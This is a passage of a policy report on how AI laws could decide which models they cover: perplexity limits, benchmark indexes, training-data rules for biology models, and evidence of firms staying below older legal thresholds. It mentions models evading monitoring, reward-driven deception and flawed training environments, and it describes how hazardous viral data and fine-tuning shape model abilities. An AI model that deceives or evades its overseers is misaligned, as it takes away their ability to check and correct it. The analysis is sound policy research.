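A milder version would be enough to escape a limit. Suppose 1% of the tokens in the test text contain a certain symbol, and a developer trains its model to assign each one a probability of one in a billion. A log-perplexity of 0.76 would rise to about 0.96, making one of the strongest models ever built look weaker than GPT-4. Larsen and colleagues think auditors could catch crude tricks by reading the training code and data, or by training the model a little further to recover hidden abilities. Some changes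 would be harder to judge. For example, a developer might have good reasons to switch to a training goal other than predicting the next token.

A limit on pre-training alone would encourage companies to put more work into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely than pre-training to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. According to 凤凰网科技, Anthropic uses thousands of environments (sets of tasks with rewards) for this kind of training and has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents.

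Besides loss, Kaplan would track the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had already proposed publishing how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies divide their computing power.

The two companies' positions are closer than the exchange suggests. Pachocki also wanted other measurements and, as Larsen and colleagues note, listed advances outside pre-training as a weakness of his own proposal. Kaplan's evidence is strong against using perplexity as the only trigger, but weaker against using it as one of several, any of which could bring a model under the rule. Larsen and colleagues support even a simple limit on perplexity, because it would slow development somewhat and others could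 improve it later. They also warn that laboratories could keep discovering better training methods without using them, then advance very quickly once the limit was lifted or broken.

### Composite indexes

A composite index combines scores from many benchmarks. Epoch's index places models on a common scale, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Because developers take the scores from finished models, the index reflects gains from reinforcement learning that perplexity does not capture.

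It can also correct some of the errors of a compute threshold. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, well above the EU's compute threshold, scores 128 on the index, while DeepSeek's R1, built on a model well below it, scores 139. Their confidence intervals, 115 to 131 and 135 to 141, don't overlap. A trigger set at 133 would have covered R1 and exempted Llama, the reverse of what the compute threshold does.

The index is less reliable for models close to a threshold. Suppose a law had set its threshold at 150 at the end of 2025. Of the models in Epoch's table, only Gemini 3 Pro had a confidence interval entirely above 150. Seven others, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, had intervals that contained 150, so their developers could reasonably have disputed the result. Epoch also lists many models with a particular setting for how long they reason before answering, so a law would have to specify which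 setting counts.

An index score is available only after training. Pimpale and colleagues compared six ways of forecasting benchmark results. Some first predict a general measure of performance, then use it to predict scores on particular tasks. Developers could use such forecasts to learn in advance that a law would probably apply, but a forecast of average progress can miss a jump like the one on Zero Energy.

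For a known danger, an average score can hide the ability that matters. For example, an index might average ten benchmarks, one of them on hacking. A specialised model that scores 95% on hacking and 30% on the other nine would average 36.5%, while a general model might score 60% on all ten. A trigger at 50% would cover the general model but not the specialised one, which is better at hacking. A law on cyberattacks could avoid this by using the hacking score alone. A law on several dangers could set a separate threshold for each, though this would require more tests and produce more borderline results to dispute.

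## Experiments on training data: whether data identifies dangerous models

Tests of finished models come late and are easy to dispute, so lawmakers could instead regulate models based on their training data. They have tried this mainly in biology, where the worrying information (how dangerous viruses work) is a small and fairly recognisable part of biological data.

### The 2023 threshold for biology models

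President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report to the federal government on their security and safety testing if their models exceeded a threshold for training compute. The general threshold was 10²⁶ operations, but it was 10²³, a thousandth of that, for models trained on "primarily biological sequence data". Biological sequences are strings of letters that stand for DNA, RNA or proteins. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

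A lower threshold made sense because biology models are small. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*, which surveyed nearly a hundred models soon after the order, found that the largest, xTrimoPGLM-100B, was trained with about 6 × 10²³ operations. That is six times the biology threshold but only 0.6% of the general one, so the general threshold would have covered none of the specialised biology models in the survey. More than a dozen models were within a factor of ten of the biology threshold. Only xTrimoPGLM-100B was clearly above it, and an American reporting duty would have been hard to enforce against its developers, Tsinghua University and a Chinese company.

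The survey found that training compute for biology models had grown eight- to tenfold a year, a rate that would soon have put many more of them over the threshold. Growth has since slowed. Epoch AI now estimates that compute for the leading protein language models, which learn from protein sequences much as chatbots learn from text, has grown about 3.7-fold a year since 2021, or tenfold every 21 months.

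Most biological data is not dangerous. In UniProtKB, a large protein database, about 97% of entries come from humans, animals, plants, bacteria and other cellular life, and about 2% come from viruses, most of which are no threat to people. A rule covering models trained on biological data would have applied equally to a model trained only on crop genomes and one trained on viruses.

In some cases, the compute part of the trigger was also more likely to cover the less capable models. The leading protein language models use roughly ten times as much compute as the leading specialised models, which predict a single property such as a protein's shape. But the specialised models do better on some tasks involving viruses.

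### Removing a subject from a language model

Researchers can test whether a dangerous ability depends on particular data by training two models that differ only in that data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep Ignorance* with language models of 6.9 billion parameters, each trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Each model took about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP to train, below even the 2023 biology threshold.

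The filter worked in two stages. A keyword list flagged any document with at least two suspicious terms, and a small language model then selected which of them to remove. The strictest version skipped the second stage and removed every flagged document, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main training run. The whole process used less than 1% of the compute needed for training.

The researchers measured knowledge with a public set of multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. The original questions were a poor test because always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer without reading them. They also ran a harder version in which the model rated each answer without seeing the alternatives.

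The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version, and their scores on other subjects showed no apparent loss. They also withstood further training on about 300 million tokens of text on the missing subject, more than ten times what earlier safeguards could resist. Filtering prevents a model from learning the material in the first place, while those earlier safeguards mostly train a finished model to suppress it.

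This is good evidence that data can matter independently of compute. The filtered and unfiltered models had the same design and used the same amount of compute, so a compute threshold would cover both or neither, even though the unfiltered one contained far more knowledge of the sensitive subject.

However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information that was given to them, for example through a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with such a tool could read the information directly, so the model might add little. A company could even use this ability by giving a filtered model a restricted library that only vetted scientists can open. The experiment is also limited because the models were small and weak by current standards, and answering questions about biology is very different from helping someone carry out an attack.

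### What Evo 2 learned without the viruses

Evo 2 is a genome language model, which predicts the next letter of a DNA sequence. Its larger version has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters. By the usual formula, that took about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, over 20 times the 2023 biology threshold. The smaller version, with 7 billion parameters and 2.4 trillion letters, took 1.0 × 10²³ FLOP by the same formula, almost exactly at the threshold. Evo 2 came out in February 2025, a month after the order was revoked.

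In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues report that they excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes (people, other animals, plants and fungi, among others) from Evo 2's training data. The model predicted these viruses' sequences poorly, and its scores did not correlate with laboratory measurements of how mutations affect the proteins of human viruses. On human and bacterial proteins, it was competitive with the best models of its kind. BioNews reports that it produced only random DNA when prompted for the excluded viruses.

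Two groups later tested how well the exclusion worked. *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black, Hanke and colleagues, 2025) examined the smaller version of Evo 2. DNA has four letters, so a model that guesses at random has a perplexity of 4. On viruses that infect humans, the model's median perplexity was about 3.8, barely better than guessing. The researchers then compared the original model with a copy trained further on human viruses, and with a control copy trained further on viruses that infect only bacteria.

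The copy trained on human viruses recovered part of the missing ability. It predicted one property of a virus absent from its training data somewhat better than chance, which neither of the other copies could do, but it performed much worse than a specialised public tool. Its advantage over the control in predicting the sequences of unfamiliar viruses was not statistically significant in a test on only 12 genomes. Black and colleagues tested the model only on prediction, not on design.

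Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) used far more test data in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* and also found partial recovery. Relearning carried over easily between closely related viruses but much less well between distant ones. They also found signs that the original model already held some relevant information internally, despite the exclusion. They stress that the resulting abilities were modest and did not amount to a real-world threat.

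So the effect of removing data lasted better in the language models than in Evo 2, although the tests were too different for a strict comparison. One plausible reason is that a fact about a virus may appear in only a few documents, and a model can't learn it without training on them. The genetic patterns of viruses overlap with those of other life, so a model may learn some of them from the genomes of other organisms. Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings (2026), in *The time window before biological AI spreads*, likewise warn that large collections of data from unregulated organisms may add to advanced abilities.

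The 2023 biology threshold would have sorted these models as follows:

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Training data | Above the biology threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evo 2, larger version | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | Genomes, without viruses that infect eukaryotes | Yes |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B | 6 × 10²³ | Proteins | Yes |
| Evo 2, smaller version | 1.0 × 10²³ | Genomes, without viruses that infect eukaryotes | Borderline |
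| Galactica-120B | Over 10²³ | Mostly text, some biological sequences | Probably not |
| *Deep Ignorance*, unfiltered | 2.3 × 10²² | Text | No |
| *Deep Ignorance*, filtered | 2.3 × 10²² | Text, without the sensitive subject | No |

The threshold would have covered Evo 2, whose makers had removed the most worrying data, but neither language model. A trigger based on the hazardous data itself would have separated the two language models correctly, but it would have exempted Evo 2, which anyone can download and train further. Someone who does so needs far less than a third of the original compute, so the EU's rule on modified models wouldn't make them responsible. A data trigger for downloadable models would have to cover people who add hazardous data later, however little compute they use.

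That group may grow. In *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, Righetti, Lukosiute and Black argue that AI coding agents are lowering the skill needed to modify biology models, and that data filtering can't be the only safeguard.

### Biosecurity data levels

A rule could instead be based on data. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) made the case for this in *Science*, after more than 100 researchers had called for controls. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) compares the idea to how the law handles sensitive health records.

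The details are in a companion paper. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, divide biological data into five levels according to what an AI model could learn from it:

| Level | Data | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everything not listed below | Open |
| 1 | General genetic and protein data on viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed, with records of use |
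| 2 | Behaviour of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals, such as which species they infect | Users with verified identities |
| 3 | Behaviour of viruses that infect humans, such as how easily they spread | Approval for each use |
| 4 | Variants more dangerous than known natural strains, from families that could cause human pandemics | Screening beforehand and the strictest controls |

At levels 3 and 4, scientists would work in a secure research environment. They would send their code to the data, and only checked results could leave. A model trained on the most hazardous data would have to stay in that environment. England's OpenSAFELY already works this way for health records, but nobody has shown that the approach works for large AI training runs.

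The trigger applies to a dataset, so the first duty falls on the laboratory that creates it, before any AI developer is involved. Scientists would classify their data before collecting it, and a committee would review their classifications by a fixed deadline. An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the rules, and scientists could appeal. Unlike much American research oversight, the rules would bind private laboratories as well as those with government grants.

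Control over data could be powerful because good data is often scarcer than computing power. *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), which summarises a National Academies report, notes that high-quality datasets are rare outside a few areas such as protein sequences and structures. Righetti and colleagues compare the cost of training AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein shapes, with the cost of the database of protein structures it learned from. Training probably cost about $1 million in 2021, while the database cost about $12 billion and took decades to build. A group without access to the data could easily afford to train a copy of the model, but not to recreate the database.

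The levels would also cover much less than the 2023 order did. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Bioinfohazards*, they would restrict an estimated 1% of biological data.

That 1% could include data that doctors urgently need. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) raises the question of how the levels would have applied in the first days of that outbreak. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions on any pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak. But scientists need to share data before they know how significant an outbreak is, so much would depend on how fast somebody could decide to lift the restrictions.

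The definitions are not yet ready for a statute. They cover data "reasonably anticipated" to teach a model certain things, but the same paper criticises existing research rules for using that phrase because it leaves too much to individual judgement. The proposed board would have to replace it with lists of virus families, data types and quantities.

The ranking's higher levels also depend on an unsettled scientific assumption, that a model needs measurements of what a virus does and can't work this out from its genetic sequence alone. The paper acknowledges that some models already predict aspects of viral fitness from sequences. If that becomes common, the ranking will need revision, because much of the sequence data is at level 1.

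### Mixed, relabelled and synthetic data

A developer could dilute its biological data to avoid the 2023 threshold, but a large general-purpose model might fall outside it without any deliberate dilution. Galactica-120B, a 2022 language model, was trained on protein and gene databases but mostly on text. Epoch AI calculates that a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP typically uses about ten trillion tokens of data, which could include all of the roughly seven billion protein sequences then known. If those sequences average 250 letters, at one token per letter, they total 1.75 trillion tokens, less than a fifth of the training data.

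A threshold based on a fixed amount of biological data would be harder to avoid by dilution than one based on a share. If a rule covered any model trained on more than 100 billion tokens of biological sequences, adding text to the training data would not exempt a model. But the rule would also cover general-purpose models whose developers had included a lot of harmless biological data.

A data rule's coverage also depends on how it labels the data. The order counted "sequence data", which leaves out articles about viruses, although *Deep Ignorance* found that such text determines what a language model knows. It also leaves out laboratory measurements, which the data levels classify as the most sensitive kind. A rule based on subject matter avoids these gaps but requires judging each document. In the final stage of training in *Deep Ignorance*, the keyword list alone removed 9.4% of documents.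 Adding the second filter cut this to 5.0%, because it classified nearly half of the documents caught by the keywords as harmless.

Synthetic data also complicates rules based on training data. The main database of experimentally determined protein structures had about 213,000 entries at the time of Epoch AI's survey, while two databases of AI-predicted structures had 986 million between them. A rule limited to experimental results would have missed nearly all of these structures. The data levels explicitly include predicted structures at level 1. For other synthetic data, a regulator would need to know which model produced it and what data that model was trained on, and the synthetic data itself may not show either.

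### Data that is already public

Axios notes that nobody can take data back once it is on the open internet. The viruses that Evo 2's makers excluded were in public databases, so other researchers could restore them. The data levels would therefore apply only to new data.

That still leaves a lot of data to control. GenBank, the main American database of DNA sequences, grew by 31% between 2022 and 2023. If it kept growing at that rate, entries added after a rule took effect would outnumber the older ones within three years. Much of the most sensitive data, on how particular changes alter a virus, may not exist yet.

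Such a rule would conflict with the scientific practice of sharing data openly. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) describes US guidance that encourages federally funded researchers to deposit their data in open repositories, with exceptions for sensitive information. The rule would also need other countries to take part, because a dataset published openly in one country is available in all of them.

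### Who can check the data

Evo 2's makers published their training data, so anyone can check that the viruses were left out. Evo 2 is unusual in having any safeguards. Villalobos and Atanasov, who track biology models for Epoch AI, found that fewer than 3% of more than 360 models had any, whether data filtering, risk evaluations or limits on access. A regulator would also have trouble applying the compute part of the old threshold, since Epoch AI has compute estimates for only 163 of the 361 models in its dataset.

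Much of the most valuable data is becoming private. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) reports that Isomorphic Labs, a drug company, attributed large gains in its latest system to unpublished data and methods. It also reports that the developer Boltz has agreed to train models on Pfizer's data. Trump and colleagues add that outsiders can't easily judge what private or state-controlled datasets contribute.

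Several leading chatbot companies have mentioned filtering harmful material from their training data. According to O'Brien and colleagues, none gave precise details of what they had removed, how much, or how they knew the filtering had worked.

With full access, an inspection would take little computing. The *Deep Ignorance* filter processed its whole training set in about a day and a half on 80 chips. It is harder to prove that the files a developer shows an inspector are the ones it used. Tamper-proof records of who accessed and changed the data would help, but Bloomfield and colleagues say they must be used consistently across every tool and storage system, which institutions often resist. Hidden markers in a dataset could help trace a leak, but present methods do not reliably keep them intact when someone edits the data.

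An inspector without access to the training data could look for traces of it in the model. *Training-Data Extraction from Genomic Language Models* (2026) studies, in 304 runs on Evo 2, whether someone can recover training sequences from the model's outputs alone. A long exact match would be strong evidence that a sequence was in the training set, but finding no match would prove little, because models don't memorise all their training data.

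Performance can also hint at training data, since a model that predicts human viruses well was probably trained on some. But Wei and colleagues found that perplexity was a poor predictor of how much a model's internal representations revealed about a virus's severity, so a poor perplexity score doesn't show that the model is safe. If inspectors have to infer the training data by testing what a model can do, they are also close to applying a capability trigger.

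### Cyberattacks and loss of control

Data triggers suit biology partly because capability triggers are hard to apply there. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* argues that dangerous abilities are harder to observe and measure in biology than in hacking, where experts had a clearer idea of the relevant threshold.

The data for hacking is much less distinctive, because attackers and defenders learn from the same code, manuals and reports of software flaws. A rule that covered every model trained on code would cover nearly all general-purpose models, and a developer that removed the code would lose one of its main products. A narrower rule might cover collections of working attacks. *Deep Ignorance* tested only biology, so it gives no direct evidence on whether removing those collections from the training data would make much difference. A model that is good at programming and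 at solving long problems might work out many attacks for itself.

To explain the difference, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small part of the training data, but not for tendencies such as being rude or going along with harmful requests. Two earlier studies removed toxic text from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate, perhaps because a model needs some exposure to bad behaviour to avoid it.

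Loss of control would involve both tendencies, such as deceiving overseers, and broad abilities, such as planning. A developer could remove every document about AI systems deceiving their overseers and still produce a deceptive model if its training rewarded deception. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning environments contributed to some recent incidents, which suggests that particular training material can matter here too. But those environments looked like ordinary training tasks, and lawmakers can't list flaws that nobody has found yet.

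## Studies of older rules: how firms behave at a legal line

Some rules outside AI have used numerical thresholds for decades, long enough for companies to adjust and for economists to measure the response. Most of these thresholds are based on company size. US limits on chip exports are closer to a compute threshold, and US health-privacy law is a long-running example of a data trigger.

### How economists detect avoidance

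Economists look for bunching, an unusual number of companies just below a legal line. Without a law, the number of companies normally falls smoothly as size increases. In this invented example, a law applies to companies with at least $100 million in yearly revenue:

| Yearly revenue | Companies expected | Companies counted |
|---|---|---|
| $85–90 million | 114 | 113 |
| $90–95 million | 108 | 110 |
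| $95–100 million | 102 | 141 |
| $100–105 million | 97 | 60 |
| $105–110 million | 92 | 90 |

A smooth curve fitted to companies well away from the line gives the number expected near it. There are 39 more companies than expected just below the line and 37 fewer just above it. More than a third of the companies that would have been just above the line seem to have found a way to stay below it.

Managers may simply like round numbers, so researchers also check years before the law existed and round numbers where no law begins.

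A count of this kind doesn't show whether a company turned business away or hid it. It also misses a large company that splits into pieces far below the line. If there is no bunching, either complying is cheap or avoiding the law is expensive.

The method needs data on many companies. Suppose researchers expected four AI models just below a compute threshold and found six. That is 50% more than expected, but chance alone would produce six or more about one time in five. With only a dozen or so developers, a regulator would learn more by asking each one for its training records.

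### France's 50-employee rules

Many French labour laws apply only to companies with 50 or more employees. In the years that economists have studied most closely, these companies had to fund a works council, set up a health and safety committee and share profits with their staff. Dismissing ten or more people at once was also more expensive for them.

*Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) uses tax records for French firms from 1995 to 2007, focusing on about 200,000 manufacturers. The number of firms jumps at 49 employees and drops sharply at 50. There is no such bulge in American data.

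Firms are also scarcer than expected at every size above the line. A fixed cost would not explain this, because a firm with 5,000 employees has no reason to shrink to save the price of one committee. Garicano and colleagues conclude that most of the burden grows with each employee, and estimate that it equals a 2.3% tax on labour. They put the total loss at 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely. Those totals depend heavily on their economic model, but the jump at 49 is visible in the raw counts.

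The drop at 50 employees is less clear in payroll records than in tax returns. This may be because the two sources count employees on different dates, but some firms may also have under-reported their staff to the tax office. The laws also use several definitions of an employee, much as California and the EU count training compute differently.

Fixed and growing costs should affect AI developers differently. Writing a safety framework costs roughly the same whether a model is slightly or far above the threshold, so this duty should mainly influence developers near the threshold. A limit on how developers use their computing, such as the one in California's SB 27, would cost more as a developer grew and could affect even the largest developers.

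The number of French firms with 49 employees is a poor guide to the number of AI developers that would avoid a compute threshold. Growing firms reach 49 employees one hire at a time, and thousands are near that size in any year. The leading AI models are already about ten times above the American compute threshold, and few of their developers would give up that much compute to avoid some paperwork.

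### American companies near the $75 million line

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after a series of accounting scandals. Under Section 404, the act's most expensive part, an outside auditor must check the internal financial controls of listed companies with a public float of at least $75 million. Public float is the market value of the shares not held by directors, managers and other insiders. Regulators repeatedly postponed the requirement for smaller companies, and Congress exempted them permanently in 2010.

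Dharmapala (2023), in *Estimating Firms' Responses to Securities Regulation Using a Bunching Approach*, collected public floats from companies' annual reports for 1993 to 2015. Each observation is one company's float in one year. He detected no bunching before 2003. For 2003 to 2015, he expected 1,121 observations between $66 million and $75 million and found 151 more, an excess of 13%. Nearly all of the excess came before 2010.

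Dharmapala cites accounting research which found that some companies stayed below the line by releasing bad news in the quarter when the law measures public float, and that others did so by classifying more of their shareholders as insiders. Relabelling shareholders doesn't change the company itself, and an AI developer could similarly move computing into a category that the law doesn't count.

*Regulatory Costs of Being Public* (Ewens, Xiao and Xu, 2021) found that companies mainly paid out more money to shareholders and borrowed to replace it. Investment did not change noticeably, although some of the earlier research had found cuts. The paper also estimates that the cost of these rules rose in the first years after the act and then declined, which may help explain why the bunching disappeared.

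The same researchers found bunching at two other lines, $25 million and $700 million. The $700 million line is especially useful because its duties changed. From 2007, companies below it had 15 extra days to file their reports, and there was no bunching. In 2012 Congress gave newly listed companies below the line much more relief, including an exemption from the auditor's check, and bunching appeared. This supports Heim and Koessler's argument that a crude threshold for AI should trigger only light duties, because companies have little reason to avoid them.

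The 2012 law also had a revenue limit of about $1 billion. Ewens and colleagues studied public float instead because they considered revenue much harder to manipulate. If they are right, SB 53's revenue test should be harder to manipulate than AB 1's test of research spending, which depends on what counts as frontier research.

Ewens and colleagues estimate that removing all the regulatory costs they measured would have raised a venture-backed company's yearly chance of going public after 2000 from 0.95% to only 1.4%. That accounts for 7.4% of the long fall in the number of listed companies, which business groups had blamed on regulation. AI developers might likewise stay out of a market because of a rule, and a count of companies near the line would not include them.

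AI developers could stay just under a line more precisely than these companies did. Public float moves with the share price, so a company trying to stay at $74 million could cross the line if its shares rose. A developer can track its compute during training and stop at 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations.

### American banks near $10 billion

After the 2008 financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act placed extra duties on banks with more than $10 billion in assets and further duties on those above $50 billion. Banks above the lower line faced yearly stress tests, supervision by a new consumer agency and a cap on the fees they collect when customers use debit cards.

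*Watch What They Do, Not What They Say* (Alvero, Ando and Xiao, 2022) compares the number of banks with $10–11 billion in assets to the number with $9–10 billion. Before the Dodd-Frank Act, there were 1.09 banks in the higher range for each one in the lower range, and afterwards there were 0.42. Nothing similar happened at $20 billion or $40 billion, where no new duties began, and the bunching below $10 billion eased after Congress relaxed the rules in 2018.

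They then worked backwards from the bunching to the cost of the rules. In their model, the profit a bank gives up by staying at the line depends only on how large it would otherwise be:

share of profit lost = 1 − (1 + ln r) ÷ r

where r is the bank's preferred size divided by the threshold. With the threshold at $10 billion, the formula gives:

| Preferred size | Profit lost by staying at $10 billion |
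|---|---|
| $10.5 billion | 0.1% |
| $11 billion | 0.4% |
| $12 billion | 1.5% |
| $15 billion | 6.3% |
| $20 billion | 15% |

A bank that shrinks slightly loses little profit, because the last loans it makes earn almost none. Doubling the cut roughly quadruples the loss. The data suggest that avoiding the duties stopped being worthwhile for banks whose preferred size was about $11 billion, which implies that the duties cost them about 0.4% of their profits. Industry surveys had put the cost at 1.8% and 9.9%.

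An AI developer probably faces a similar curve, although nobody has measured it. If so, even a light duty might lead a developer just above the threshold to train a slightly smaller model. The formula is based on how banks raise and lend money, so its percentages don't apply to AI.

*Differential bank behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act size thresholds* (Bouwman, Hu and Johnson, 2018) found that banks just below the thresholds increased their lending more slowly. Some of the restricted business also moved elsewhere. Financial technology companies offered accounts and cards through partner banks below $10 billion, which could still collect the higher card fees. According to the International Center for Law & Economics (2026), such partnerships have flourished partly because of those fees. An AI company could similarly build its products on a model from a developer below the threshold, without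 either company having to shrink.

The $10 billion line doesn't rise with inflation. It now covers about 130 institutions, up from about 80 when Congress enacted it. A fixed compute threshold has the same problem, but the number of models above it can grow that much in a year or two.

Regulators also measure a bank's size in different ways. The cap on card fees depends on assets at the end of the calendar year, so a bank could sell assets in December and buy them back in January. The stress tests use an average over four quarters, which makes a brief reduction much less useful. A test of AI research spending could use an average over several years for the same reason.

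### Chips designed to fall below an export limit

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that controls exports, restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. BIS wanted to limit the computing available there for training powerful models.

The main restriction covered chips that reached both a performance score of 4,800 and a speed of 600 gigabytes a second for exchanging data with other chips. The score is the chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. The restriction narrowly covered Nvidia's A100, which performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, for a score of 4,992, and exchanges data at 600 gigabytes a second.

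About a month later Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which did arithmetic as fast as the A100 but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes a second. It then made a similar version of its newer H100, the H800. Because the rule covered only chips that met both conditions, Nvidia could choose whichever condition was easier to avoid. DeepSeek trained V3, the model that fell well below both the European and American compute thresholds, on 2,048 H800s in about two months.

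In October 2023 BIS dropped the data-exchange test, so a score of 4,800 was enough by itself. It also introduced performance density, the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, to stop companies from replacing one large chip with several small, powerful ones. Data-centre chips with lower scores needed a licence or advance notice to BIS, mainly if they scored at least 2,400, or at least 1,600 with a density of 3.2 or more.

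Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored 2,368 and had a density of about 2.9.

| Chip | Performance score | Data exchange (gigabytes a second) | October 2022 rule | October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Covered | Covered |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Not covered | Covered |
| H100 | About 15,800 | 900 | Covered | Covered |
| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 | Not covered | Covered |
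| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Not covered | Not covered |

The A800 and H800 come close to pure gaming of the rule, since their slower connections made them only somewhat less useful for training. The H20 is a more mixed case because it was much worse for training, with about 15% of the H100's arithmetic performance. But it could read its memory faster than the H100, which matters a great deal when a model generates answers. BIS had limited the property that mattered most for training just before developers began to rely more on computing done when a model is used.

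In April 2025 the American government began requiring licences for the H20 and for chips with similar memory or connection speeds. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge, largely for chips it could no longer sell. That summer the government said it would grant licences after all.

The government later went much further and was willing to waive the limit, so Nvidia didn't need to design around it. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that in January 2026, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's then chief executive, officials began to consider sales of the H200 case by case. The H200 does arithmetic as fast as the H100, so its score is more than six times the H20's. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* adds that the official overseeing BIS pressed staff to approve sales faster.

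The Chinese government then restricted imports. By November, around 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong, and Nvidia said it had stopped shipping them. It had sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the previous quarter.

Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents a new rule, in force since 19 November, as a way to stop companies from using foreign data centres to avoid the restrictions. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing to companies with a headquarters or parent company in China or certain other countries. The limit is a combined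 performance score of 12 million, or about 760 H200 chips.

The new rule adds together data centres that are networked to work as one, so a customer can't avoid it simply by dividing its work among them. But the rule depends on what the exporter knows about the final user, so it may give exporters a reason not to ask. It also requires licences for shipments to five more countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, because chips sent there might end up in China.

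Nvidia was a single, highly visible company that sold the A800 and H20 openly, so officials could see each gap in the rules almost immediately. This didn't prevent the avoidance, because the chips were legal, and officials took about a year to close the first gap and 18 months to close the second. AI developers would be similarly easy to watch if someone checks their compute figures, but how much that helps depends on how quickly officials can change the rules. BIS can rewrite its own rules and the European Commission can amend the AI Act's thresholds, but California's definitions change only when the legislature acts.

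Nvidia had a much stronger incentive to design around the limits than developers have under current frontier AI laws. It stood to lose billions of dollars in sales, enough to justify designing new products. A developer covered by SB 53 can still sell its model to anyone and only has to publish documents and report incidents. If a future law banned models above a threshold or delayed their release by many months, developers would have an incentive more like Nvidia's.

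### Health data outside the doctor's office

HIPAA, a 1996 law, is the main American protection for the privacy of medical records. Whether it applies depends on both the data and who holds it. It covers identifiable health information held by health insurers, most doctors and hospitals, the firms that process their claims, and contractors that handle the data for them. If a woman tells her doctor she is pregnant, HIPAA protects the record, but it usually doesn't protect the same fact when she enters it in an app she downloaded herself.

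Congress wrote HIPAA before smartphones existed, and a lot of health data has since moved to companies the law doesn't cover. In 2019 Huckvale, Torous and Larsen tested 36 popular apps for depression and quitting smoking. They found that 29 sent data to Google or Facebook for advertising or analytics, often without properly disclosing it. HIPAA had never covered most of the apps' makers, and the test, which measured what the apps did with data, gives no reason to think the makers had arranged their businesses to avoid the law.

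Companies can also deliberately remove data from HIPAA's coverage. The law stops applying to a hospital's records if the hospital removes 18 kinds of identifying detail, such as names and exact dates, and does not know that the rest could identify someone. Patients are then harder to identify, though a buyer with enough other information may still identify some of them. A similar exemption would work badly for dangerous biological data, because deleting a virus's name from a file wouldn't make its genetic sequence any less useful for training a model.

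The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has filled part of the gap. Its 2009 rule requires some holders of health records outside HIPAA to tell people about data breaches. The FTC first enforced the rule in 2023, against GoodRx, a prescription discount company. It alleged that GoodRx had shared users' health information with advertisers, and the company paid $1.5 million. In the same year BetterHelp, an online counselling service, agreed to pay $7.8 million over similar allegations, which the FTC brought under its general powers. The FTC amended the rule in 2024 to make clear that it covers health apps and that sharing data without permission counts as a breach.

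These remedies mostly work after a company has shared the data. Washington State's My Health My Data Act, which took effect in 2024, goes further. It requires companies of any size to get consent for many uses of health data outside HIPAA. It also covers health inferences drawn from other information, such as a shop's guess from a customer's purchases that she is pregnant. This closes much of the gap, but ordinary retailers now have to work out whether they hold health data.

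HIPAA's coverage still depends on who holds the data when AI is involved. A hospital's contractor has HIPAA duties when it uses a language model on patient records, but if a patient pastes the same records into a consumer chatbot, HIPAA usually no longer covers that copy. Rules on dangerous biological data could fail in the same way if they covered only certain holders, such as laboratories with government grants. The biosecurity data levels that Bloomfield and colleagues propose would avoid this because they bind private laboratories too.

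Regulators would have to monitor far more people under a rule based on who holds the data than under one based on who trains frontier models, because only a few dozen companies can afford to train a frontier model, while anyone with a hard drive can keep a copy of a dataset.

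## Audits of rules triggered by use: hiring tools and other high-stakes decisions

A rule that depends on how people use AI has no numerical threshold, so economists can't look for companies bunching just below one. Most of the evidence comes from researchers and auditors who have checked employers one at a time.

Most of these rules list the decisions lawmakers consider sensitive, such as who gets a job, a loan or a place at a school. They then cover any AI system that makes one of those decisions or has enough influence on it. Deciding which systems qualify is harder than listing the decisions, because a person usually makes the final choice and someone has to judge how much the software contributed.

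### New York City's law on hiring tools

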